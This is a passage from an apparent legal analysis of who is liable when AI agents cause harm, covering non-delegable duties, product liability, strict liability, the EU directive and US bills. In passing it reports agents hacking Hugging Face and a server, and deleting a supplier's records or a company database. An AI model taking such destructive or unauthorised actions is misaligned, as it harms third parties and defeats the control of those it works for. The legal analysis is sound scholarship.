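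The judge, Rita Lin, has ruled that Mobley may try to prove that Workday was the employers' agent, but she has not decided whether it was. In May 2025 she provisionally let applicants join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Sellers reports that in June 2026 she also refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to flag applicants. Workday denies wrongdoing and is asking her to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in it. She will hear that request on 9 March 2027, together with Workday's opposition to class claims that could cover millions of applicants. Workday also argues that whether it acted as an agent can be judged only separately for each job. If she agrees, many applicants would have to prove separately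 how much of each hiring decision the employer had handed over.

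## Duties that cannot be handed to someone else

Barclays was not liable for Dr Bates because he was an independent contractor, and the travel company could make the same argument about its agent. But the rule that protects people who hire contractors is "subject to numerous exceptions", as the California Supreme Court has put it. In those cases, a business that hands work to a competent contractor is still liable if the contractor does it carelessly. Lawyers call the business's obligation a non-delegable duty.

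### The American exceptions and *Maloney v Rath*

The American Law Institute stated the contractor rule in section 409 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) and then spent twenty sections qualifying it. Sections 410 to 415 deal with the hirer's own carelessness, such as choosing an incompetent contractor. Sections 416 to 429 deal mainly with work for which even a careful hirer is liable, including:

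- work that is likely to injure people unless someone takes special precautions (section 416);
- maintaining equipment for an activity that threatens serious injury or death (section 423);
- safety precautions that a statute or regulation requires (section 424);
- work that the hirer has reason to know will probably involve a trespass on land or a nuisance (section 427B);
- services that a customer reasonably believes the hirer is providing itself (section 429).

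Sections 55 to 65 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* replaced this list in 2012. They keep most of the exceptions but treat them as vicarious liability for a contractor's tort. A judge who applied that wording literally to an AI agent would have the same problem as under respondeat superior, because the agent has committed no tort for which the deployer could be vicariously liable.

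*Maloney v. Rath*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1968, is the closest precedent for a careful person who relies on a machine that others should have made safe. Maloney was waiting at a traffic signal when Rath's brakes failed and Rath's car hit hers. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes three months earlier, and had inspected and repaired the car after another collision two weeks before the accident. He had fitted a hydraulic hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have spotted the fault.

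Chief Justice Roger Traynor accepted that Rath had not been careless. He also refused to make motorists strictly liable for brake failures. He reasoned that most accidents have several causes, and that settling claims would be chaotic until courts had worked out who owed what to whom. But he held that Rath's duty to take reasonable care of her brakes was non-delegable, so she was liable for the mechanic's carelessness. A car's owner benefits from using it, chooses the mechanic, can insist on one who is able to pay, and can buy insurance. Traynor thought that non-delegable duties reduced the need for strict liability because they helped the victims of careless work find a defendant who could pay.

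Most of these reasons apply to the travel company. It benefits from the agent, chose the developer and could insure itself. But it is less likely to get a promise of indemnity from the developer, the protection Traynor assumed a car owner could demand from a mechanic. IMDA reports that members of the Singapore working group worried that companies with more bargaining power could disclaim liability for many incidents involving agents.

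The decision's legal basis is harder to apply to agents. Traynor relied on sections 423 and 424 because badly maintained cars can kill people and California's Vehicle Code required working brakes. Correcting a booking threatens nobody's life, so the supplier would need a statute requiring precautions for agents. For example, if a legislature required human confirmation before an agent deleted other people's data, a deployer could not excuse a missed confirmation by blaming the developer's faulty software.

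Such a statute might also help victims with proof. The California Supreme Court (1968) decided *Clark v Dziabas* alongside *Maloney*. A brake line had burst where somebody had soldered it. An expert called the soldering "very amateurish", but nobody knew who had done it or when. The court allowed the car's owner to try to prove that the defect existed before he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed it. If he succeeded, he would not be liable, because neither he nor anyone he had hired would have been careless.

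Breaking a safety statute raises a presumption of negligence in California, so the owner had to explain the failure. Under a similar presumption for agents, the travel company, not the supplier, would have to get evidence from the developer. The travel company could at least make access to test results a condition of its contract.

### The five conditions in *Woodland*

English law on these duties now depends largely on the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000, a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. The swimming teacher and lifeguard worked for a contractor, so the council responsible for the school was not vicariously liable for them. The court held that the council still had a duty to ensure that whoever ran the lesson took care. It sent the case back for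 trial, and in 2015 a High Court judge found the teacher and lifeguard negligent and the council liable.

Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, wanted to keep the exception narrow. He said that a high degree of risk was not enough to make a duty non-delegable, and set out five conditions for duties that arise from a relationship of protection.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to read blood tests and adjust patients' doses of a blood-thinning drug. When the laboratory changes the layout of its reports, the agent reads the wrong number and doubles a patient's dose, causing a serious bleed. The hospital had chosen and tested the agent with care.

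| Condition | The hospital's agent and the patient | The travel company's agent and the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant for protection | Yes | No. The supplier is a business that runs its own systems |
| An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's custody or care and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect them | Yes. The hospital accepted her for treatment | No. They did business, but the travel company never undertook to protect the supplier |
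| The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty | Yes. She cannot choose who or what sets the dose | The supplier had no say over the agent, but there was no protective duty to perform |
| The defendant delegated an integral part of the duty to a third party, along with the care and control that go with it | Probably, if the agent or its developer can count as the third party | No. Correcting a booking is the travel company's own business |
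| The third party was negligent in doing the delegated work itself, not in some side matter | Uncertain, because software cannot be negligent in law | Uncertain for the same reason |

The patient has a strong case on every point except the agent's legal status. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered a similar example in which an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the taskforce thought the trust could not escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. A&O Shearman adds that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

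The hospital's inability to control the agent would not help it. The Court of Appeal had once suggested that these duties arose only if the defendant controlled the place where the injury happened. Lord Sumption disagreed and held that the duties depend on control over the claimant. As for control of the place, he wrote that a defendant is liable for a contractor's work "in spite of the fact that he may have none".

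Lady Hale, who agreed with him, imagined three girls whose swimming teachers or lifeguards all make the same careless mistake. The first girl attends a fee-paying school, the council employs the second girl's teacher, and the third girl's teacher works for a contractor. She thought it would puzzle ordinary people if only the third girl had no claim against her school. It would be just as odd if a patient could sue the hospital when an employed or agency pharmacist doubled her dose, but not when an AI agent did.

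Private businesses can owe the same duty. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed it to patients treated by self-employed dentists. Employers have long owed a similar duty to their staff. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging* (1987), a young deckhand lost a leg because a tug's captain, who worked for another company, put the engine in reverse too soon. The deckhand's employer was liable because it had to ensure a safe system of work, whoever ran it. If an agent routing forklift trucks in a warehouse sent one into a worker, the worker could make the same argument.

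The duty covers only what the defendant has undertaken to provide. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that the Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital's negligence towards soldiers' families, because the army had only arranged their treatment, not provided it. A clinic that only told patients about another company's health agent would probably not be liable for the same reason. Lord Sumption also approved *Farraj v King's Healthcare* (2010), in which a hospital had sent a tissue sample to an independent laboratory. The hospital was not liable for the laboratory's work because the person concerned was not the hospital's patient.

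The supplier would be little better off if the travel company had agreed to look after the supplier's records. People paid to store or clean other people's goods must ensure that anyone they pass the goods to takes care of them, and the UK Supreme Court treated this as a similar duty. But the duty depends on possession, and in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) the Court of Appeal held that nobody can possess an electronic database in the legal sense.

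### Could running an agent count as dangerous work?

The supplier could also rely on the exception for dangerous work, which does not require a relationship of protection. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema. The photographers lit the room by igniting magnesium powder, which set fire to the curtains. The Court of Appeal held the company liable to the cinema's owners because the work was "extra-hazardous".

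Judges have since become wary of this exception. Lord Sumption thought many of the decisions drew an arbitrary line between everyday and exceptional dangers, and that courts might need to reconsider them. In *Biffa Waste v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the Court of Appeal confined the exception to activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. The travel company could have made its agent much safer by limiting its access, so ordinary office use of an agent does not qualify.

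The American exceptions also fit poorly. Section 416 concerns physical harm. Section 427B, on trespass, refers to land and requires that the hirer have reason to know that the work will probably involve a trespass, though it seems more relevant than Section 416. Even if a court treated a computer system like land, few people would expect a break-in when they ask someone to correct a booking.

The Singapore group disagreed about whether to apply a related rule to AI agents. The rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The reservoir's owner was liable without personal fault, even though contractors had built it. Some members saw a useful analogy between escaping water and an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were cautious about describing agents as dangerous things. IMDA notes that courts have applied the rule to activities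 such as hot works, which include welding.

The argument for treating an agent as dangerous is strongest when its purpose makes it dangerous. An agent that runs a chemical plant, for example, could injure many people. The models that OpenAI had made less likely to refuse requests, and that broke into Hugging Face, are also more plausible candidates than a booking assistant. A court willing to extend the exception to financial harm might accept such a case. Extending it to every agent would mean ignoring Lord Sumption's warning against letting the degree of risk decide the question.

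### Careless work by something that cannot be careless

A hospital patient must still show that somebody was careless. Lady Hale explained that a defendant with a non-delegable duty is liable without personal fault because it had to ensure that whoever did the work was not at fault. *Clark* supports the same view. If the hospital and the developer both took reasonable care, and an AI agent cannot be careless in law, nobody seems to have broken the duty.

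Lawyers' accounts of the taskforce's view leave room for doubt on this point. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the *Woodland* rule as liability for another party's negligence. *AI and liability* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) reports that the taskforce thought the holder of such a duty would probably be liable when an AI caused the harm the holder had to guard against, even if the holder was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. The two descriptions lead to the same result if the developer was careless, but not necessarily if it was careful.

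Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that when a clinician has reasonably relied on an AI tool whose output was wrong, the defendant will argue that there was no negligence and that the claim fails. That argument is convincing for the clinician, but the hospital has a separate duty, and a court could take three approaches to deciding whether the hospital breached it.

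#### Comparing the agent with a competent person

A court could judge the agent's work as if a person had done it, much as the European expert group proposed. If the agent misread a legible report and doubled a patient's dose, the hospital would be liable, because no competent pharmacist would make that mistake. The patient could prove her case with her medical notes and an expert on drug doses, without learning how the developer had trained the model.

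Applying a non-delegable duty to an AI agent's work requires less new law than applying vicarious liability, because whoever does the work need not have committed a tort. In *X v Bedfordshire County Council* (1995), Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a hospital is liable for its staff's negligent acts even if the staff member owed the patient no duty of care. He was talking about people, but if the standard of the work matters more than the worker's own legal duties, judging an agent's work by the same standard would be a fairly small change.

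A hospital still gains from using a safer system under this comparison, although it might object that the comparison penalises it for doing so. Suppose its pharmacists made five careless dosing errors a year, and the agent makes two that would be careless in a pharmacist. The hospital was liable for five errors a year and is now liable for two.

The comparison could be too lenient where agents are better than people. An agent might miss a dangerous combination of drugs that most other agents would notice but no pharmacist would. The standard may rise over time. The taskforce thought that a radiologist might be negligent for not using an effective AI system to find tumours. Clyde & Co expects courts to keep using the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), which asks whether a responsible body of professionals would support what the defendant did. If responsible pharmacists come to rely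 on software that catches such combinations, a hospital whose agent misses them will be harder to defend.

#### Looking for carelessness by the developer

A court could instead treat the developer as the third party to which the hospital delegated the work. This fits the wording of *Woodland* more easily, because a company can be negligent, and it puts the developer in the position of the mechanic in *Maloney*. It could also help a patient to whom the developer of a general-purpose model owes no duty of care, as the taskforce thought likely for unforeseeable uses. On Lord Browne-Wilkinson's reasoning, the developer's carelessness could still put the hospital in breach of its own duty to the patient.

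But the hospital could reply that buying a tool is not delegation. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a piece of metal flew off a tool and blinded a worker in one eye. The manufacturer had been careless, but the House of Lords held that the employer was not liable because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. The taskforce's example suggests that a hospital's position is different when the tool performs part of the diagnosis. The argument for holding the hospital liable is more persuasive for an agent that sets doses by itself than for software that displays a scan, because the agent does a job the hospital would otherwise give to its staff.

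Parliament reversed the result in *Davie* for employees. Under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, an employer is liable for an injury from defective equipment if the defect was a third party's fault, even if nobody can identify that party. A similar statute for agents would spare patients having to work out which company in a long supply chain made the mistake.

They would still have to show that one of them had made a mistake, and might need the developer's test results to do so. If the developer had tested the agent thoroughly and could not reasonably have anticipated the laboratory's new layout, the patient would lose. But she would win if the court compared the agent's conduct with a pharmacist's.

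#### Guaranteeing the result

The older cases do not support making a hospital liable whenever its agent injures a patient, however careful everyone was. That rule would be the simplest for patients, but it would amount to strict liability. In *Hughes v Percival* (1883), a builder cut into the wall between two houses and part of both collapsed. Lord Blackburn held that the owner who had hired him had to ensure reasonable skill and care, but did not have to guarantee that the neighbour's wall would be unharmed. Traynor made the same distinction when he refused to hold Rath strictly liable.

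A guarantee would also be hard to define in medicine. Blood-thinning drugs sometimes cause bleeding even at the correct dose, and few people would make a hospital pay for that bleeding just because an agent chose the dose. To exclude such cases, a legislature would have to define an error, and would probably end up asking what a competent pharmacist or a better agent would have done.

The comparison with a competent person is therefore the most useful of the three for a court that wants to build on existing law. It makes hospitals liable for the wrong dose even when the developer was careful, but not for every bad outcome. No English court has yet adopted it for software.

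Few official papers discuss non-delegable duties. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce added its discussion of them in its final statement. The Singapore group's list of relevant doctrines covers contract, negligence, *Rylands v Fletcher*, product liability and agency, but not non-delegable duties. The taskforce's hospital example may still influence judges because, as Whittaker notes, courts have widely cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

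### A defendant the victim can identify

A non-delegable duty lets victims sue someone they can already identify. Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had broken in, but a patient knows which hospital treated her and does not have to find out who trained the hospital's AI model, built the application or last updated it. Lord Sumption made a similar point about parents, who generally know nothing about the contractors that schools choose. A hospital that pays damages can try to recover some of the money from the developer.

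The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected to such duties in 1956 because he thought that only the person at fault should pay. He doubted that victims needed protection against contractors who could not pay, since contractors "are often far wealthier than their employers". Lady Hale replied that large organisations now often outsource work to much poorer and underinsured firms. Her reply may hold for a hospital that buys an agent from a start-up, but Williams's description fits a travel company with $200,000 in assets that buys one from a developer worth billions. If the travel company were liable, the supplier could identify a defendant, but the company would be unable to pay.

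A careful hospital might also object that the rule punishes it for something it could not have prevented. Members of the Singapore group raised this objection to strict liability in general, arguing that it discourages companies from investing in testing because it treats those that did the same as those that did not. Others answered that even the careful companies had deployed agents they knew were unpredictable.

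A better answer is that the hospital chose to replace a person with an agent. When it employed pharmacists, it was vicariously liable for their careless mistakes, however well it had trained them. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly that liability for contractors' mistakes added little to what schools had always had to pay, because until recently schools had employed most of the people whose work they now outsourced. The hospital also still has an incentive to test its agent, because it avoids paying for any mistake it prevents.

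That answer is weaker for private individuals. Alice, whose personal AI assistant hacked a server to get her into a class, had not used it to replace an employee. Lord Sumption noted that parents who hand a child to a swimming instructor are not normally liable for the instructor's negligence, although a school would be, because schools use paid professionals to provide a service. Alice's position is closer to the parents' than to the school's.

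The travel company has no such excuse. To save money, it gave an agent a job that an employee used to do. It would probably have been liable if the employee had deleted the supplier's records while correcting a booking. But *Woodland* does not apply, because the supplier was never in the company's care, so the company can avoid that liability by replacing the employee with software.

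## Making the developer liable directly

The travel company cannot pay for the supplier's records even if a court holds it liable, and a negligence claim against the developer requires a duty of care. Two other doctrines let a victim sue the developer without proving that duty. Product liability covers businesses that sell defective products, and a separate rule covers activities that remain dangerous no matter how carefully people do them. Lawyers call both strict liability, although the label is misleading when the claim is about a product's design.

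### Is an AI model a product?

In most American states, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect does to people and their property, even if they are not customers. In *Elmore v American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft apparently came loose, and the car crossed the road and hit another. The California Supreme Court held that people in the second car could rely on product liability just as a buyer could. Similarly, the supplier would not need a contract with the developer to rely on product liability.

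It is less certain that a model is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible property sold commercially, plus anything whose distribution and use are similar enough, and excludes services. The software in a car's brakes is part of a tangible product, but the travel company pays for access to an agent that runs on someone else's servers, which looks more like a service.

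In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, but remarked that software might be one. *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge let a product liability claim against the developer go ahead, which UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats as a sign that courts are beginning to see AI systems as products. However, the judge allowed the claim only as far as it concerned the app's design, not the ideas the chatbot expressed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before any appeal court had considered the point. One writer, according to slides from George Mason University (2026), was therefore premature in calling the ruling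 AI's "Big Tobacco Moment".

The judge's distinction should help people harmed by AI agents. A chatbot's answer is arguably expression, but few people would call it expression when an agent deletes a supplier's records.

English law is less promising. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), an appeal judge thought that a disk was goods but that the program on it, taken alone, was not. The Act also covers property damage only if the property was for private use, so the supplier would lose even if a court decided that a model was goods.

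### Design defects

American law recognises three kinds of product defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the seller is then liable even if it took all possible care. The supplier would most naturally allege a design defect. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

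The supplier might propose an agent that asks for confirmation before deleting anything in another company's system. That design would cost little and leave the agent useful, so the supplier would have a good case. But if the only alternative was the extra training, which costs the developer $20 million and prevents $2.5 million in losses, a court would not call that design reasonable. The five suppliers whose losses did not result from anyone's carelessness would again recover nothing.

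The design test therefore weighs much the same costs and benefits as negligence. Its practical advantage is that the parties argue about the model rather than about what the developer's staff knew and did. An expert could run the same version of the model on similar tasks and count how often it deletes things, if the developer still makes that version available.

California gives claimants more help. Under *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer, which has the test results, would have to justify its design.

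Claiming a manufacturing defect would suit the supplier best, because it would not have to show that the developer was careless. Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and a model that deletes records without being asked may depart from them. But a manufacturing defect usually means that one item was made incorrectly, and the travel company's agent is identical to every other copy of that version. A court would therefore probably treat the tendency to delete records as a design defect.

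### Poor controllability as a defect

Courts have long treated missing safety controls as design defects. In *Bexiga v Havir Manufacturing* (1972), a punch press with no safety device crushed a young worker's hand. One proposed device was a pair of buttons that required both hands to start the press. The manufacturer argued that factories customarily added guards themselves. New Jersey's Supreme Court let the claim go to a jury, because a manufacturer that could fit a safety device should not leave that to buyers, who might not do it.

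By the same reasoning, a developer could not always avoid liability by arguing that the travel company should have limited its agent's permissions. If the developer could have built in a confirmation step, the agent may be defective without one.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is the most detailed attempt to write this into a statute. It is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an American group that lobbies for stricter control of advanced AI. The bill would classify frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, as products and their developers as manufacturers. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether people had a real ability to "understand, direct, and countermand its operations".

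Under the bill, the controls an agent needs depend on how independently it works. An agent that works interactively should support approval of each action. One that works under supervision should let a person monitor it and intervene in real time. An agent that works alone within a limited field should have preset boundaries, and people should still be able to monitor, change and halt it. A court would also ask whether operators had enough information to spot danger and could act quickly enough. A control that is impractical in real conditions does not protect the developer from liability. For example, PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so an off switch would have been little use.

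The word "understand" may set too high a standard, since every frontier model may fail to meet it. The bill softens this by making control one factor among several and requiring courts to consider the state of the art, but a developer that follows the state of the art could still be liable.

Deployers cause some failures of control themselves. Suppose the agent offered a confirmation step and the travel company turned it off to save time. The developer could fairly say that the design was safe, but that defence would depend on whether the step was practical. If the agent asked for approval two hundred times a day, mostly for trivial actions, the developer should have expected customers to disable the step.

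### Abnormally dangerous activities

The other route does not require a defect. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. An activity qualifies if:

1. it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care; and
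2. it is not in common usage.

Blasting with dynamite is the standard example of an activity that carries strict liability, which means that neighbours can claim compensation for harm even if the person blasting took precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger, which also carries strict liability.

Weil's legal claim is more cautious than the comparison suggests. A forum commenter wrote that even Weil thought advanced AI very unlikely to meet the definition, and Weil objected, quoting his paper. He considers it clear that training and deploying frontier models are not in common usage, at least with current technology, because they require so much computing power. That leaves the first condition, on which he expected disagreement.

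The second condition may be harder to satisfy than he suggests. Under the Restatement's commentary, an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it out. Its example is the supply of electricity, which qualifies because wires run to most buildings and the public accepts them. A developer whose agents work in thousands of offices could make the same argument.

On the first condition, the developer would rely on *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because careful maintenance and inspection can prevent such leaks and negligence law already gives people a reason to take care. A developer would argue that limited permissions and confirmation steps can likewise prevent agents from causing harm. A claimant would need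 evidence that serious physical harm remains likely after everyone has taken these precautions. Such evidence is easier to imagine for a model that can help design a pathogen than for a booking agent.

Courts have also distinguished between making a dangerous thing and using it. In *Copier v Smith & Wesson* (1998), a woman whose former husband had shot her sued the gun's manufacturer. A federal appeals court held that making handguns was not an abnormally dangerous activity under Utah law. A developer that publishes its model's weights resembles the gun manufacturer. The distinction gives less protection to a developer that runs the model on its own servers, because that developer is still carrying on the activity when the harm happens.

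Even if a court accepted Weil's argument, strict liability would cover only the kind of harm that made the activity dangerous. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The farmer lost because blasting is considered dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for frightening animals. A court that found frontier AI abnormally dangerous because it might cause mass casualties could likewise hold that deleted bookings were a different kind of harm. Section 20 would also require the travel company's supplier to show physical harm.

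Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answers another objection from Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who thinks it premature to rely on existing tort law while norms for AI are still forming. Frazier also fears that differing state rules would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers. His point about norms has some force against negligence, where a judge needs to know what careful developers do, but less against strict liability, which does not depend on a standard of care.

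### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Legislation in the European Union has settled the question that *Garcia* left open. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, defines software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

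A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that it took care.

Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive makes the manufacturer responsible for as long as it controls the product, and the ability to supply software updates counts as control. A developer that hosts a model is therefore liable for defects that an update introduces and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

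In an EU country, the hospital patient whose agent doubled her dose of a blood-thinning drug could sue the developer directly. She would have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she had presented a plausible case, a court could order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer failed to comply, the court would presume that the agent was defective. It would presume the same if she showed that an obvious malfunction had injured her in ordinary use, or that the agent breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee and stop them, so where that requirement applies, poor controllability could itself lead the court to presume a defect.

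A further presumption applies to complex technology. If the patient faced excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effect, despite the disclosure, she would need to show only that the defect or effect was likely. The developer could rebut any of these presumptions.

The developer could also argue that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, though member states may restrict this defence. For a hosted model, that knowledge includes whatever emerges while the developer keeps control. The defect might therefore be undiscoverable before an agent's first break-in, but it would be discoverable after that.

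The directive would not help Hugging Face, PocketOS or the travel company's supplier, because only natural persons, not companies, can claim under it. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss does not count. If Alice's agent had wiped another customer's family photographs when it hacked the document host, that customer could claim compensation, but a customer whose files the agent only exposed could not.

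A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped businesses because it covered fault-based claims by any victim. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. National fault laws, which differ between member states, still govern claims outside the new directive.

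### The White House position and the American bills

The Trump administration thinks existing American law is enough. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Stanciuc reports that Bessent told Congress safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October 2026, a new White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

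Existing law does not yet provide what Bessent describes. Eastland notes that few precedents define who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer must be. Developers would not know their liability until courts in each state had ruled on whether a model is a product. Bessent's statement also fits poorly with a "light-touch" federal framework described by The Fulcrum, under which developers would not be liable for other people's misuse of their tools and Congress would avoid open-ended liability.

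Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators on 30 September that state tort law was flexible enough to serve as a basis for holding AI companies accountable. He nonetheless urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) also calls for changes to the law.

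Members of Congress have put forward three proposals. The oldest is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley. Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes in detail. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The Future of Life Institute wrote two bills for state legislatures, its product liability bill and the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act.

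| Proposal | Who is liable | For what | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers. Deployers only if they substantially modify or deliberately misuse the system, or if the developer cannot be made to answer | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational injury, serious mental distress | Reasonable care in design and warnings, breach of an express warranty, or strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
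| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and those who operate agents | Hacking by agents | Developers: lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Operators: knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm that agents cause | Liable even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 |
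| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, plus distributors and deployers whose conduct contributed | Harm that the state's product liability law covers | Defect, with weak human control as a factor | Campaign group's model bill |
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers only | Catastrophic harm | Strict liability | Campaign group's model bill |

None of the three congressional proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Accounts of the Hawley-Murphy bill's status differ. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, while the senators' press release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announce".

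The AI LEAD Act would remove several of the supplier's difficulties. It treats every AI system as a product and covers financial injury. It defines design to include unexpected behaviours that appear in the system, so a developer could not argue that the deletion was not part of the design. It would also let a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence.

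The bill has two large gaps. First, it makes a developer strictly liable for a "defective condition", however careful the developer was, but does not define the phrase. A judge who borrowed the alternative-design test, which the bill expressly attaches to the claim for careless design, would remove most of the strictness. Second, the bill does not include a separate claim for manufacturing defects, as Bexis (2025) points out on a blog about drug and medical device litigation.

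The other gap concerns who can sue. One section's heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the Act lets only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals bring a case. The supplier is a company, so it might have no claim of its own. It could not sue the travel company under the Act either, because a court would have to dismiss the claim against a deployer that had neither modified nor misused the system if the developer was before the court and could pay.

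The Hawley-Murphy bill is narrower but fits the travel case well. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose intent requirement is an obstacle when no person planned the break-in. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Ohm told senators that accounts of the Hugging Face incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argued that after several such hacks no AI company can say it does not know what its agents can do. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, would not bring a charge under the Act's present wording.

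The bill would make Kajunju's argument much easier, because it would be enough that a developer should have known its agent could hack. The hacking statute already lets victims who have lost at least $5,000 sue for the cost of restoring data and losses from interrupted service. If the bill keeps that remedy, the supplier would not have to show that records are property. It would still have to prove that the developer lacked reasonable safeguards, so it would lose against a developer that had them. 葉 reports that liability would be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

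Trahan's CLAIM Act is the only one of the three that would clearly make a careful developer pay for what its agents do. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If the final text covers lost data, the developer would owe all five suppliers their $5,000,000. Congress would also have to decide which losses count as harm.

The ARCH Act would settle Weil's argument by declaring the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, but only for catastrophes, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months. Even if deleted records counted as property, reaching the last threshold would take more than a thousand incidents like the supplier's. The Act exempts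 unaffiliated deployers but leaves them liable under other laws. It covers only developers that have carried out a training run using more than a set amount of computing power, provisionally 10²⁶ operations, so a company that achieved the same capabilities with less could fall outside it.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove a defect when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. That applies equally to someone who has lost $1 million, so it does not explain why strict liability should begin at $1 billion. A better justification for the threshold is that section 20 has always required an exceptional danger.

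Both model bills and the AI LEAD Act would restrict contracts that limit or shift the developer's liability.

### How British law dealt with drivers who no longer drive

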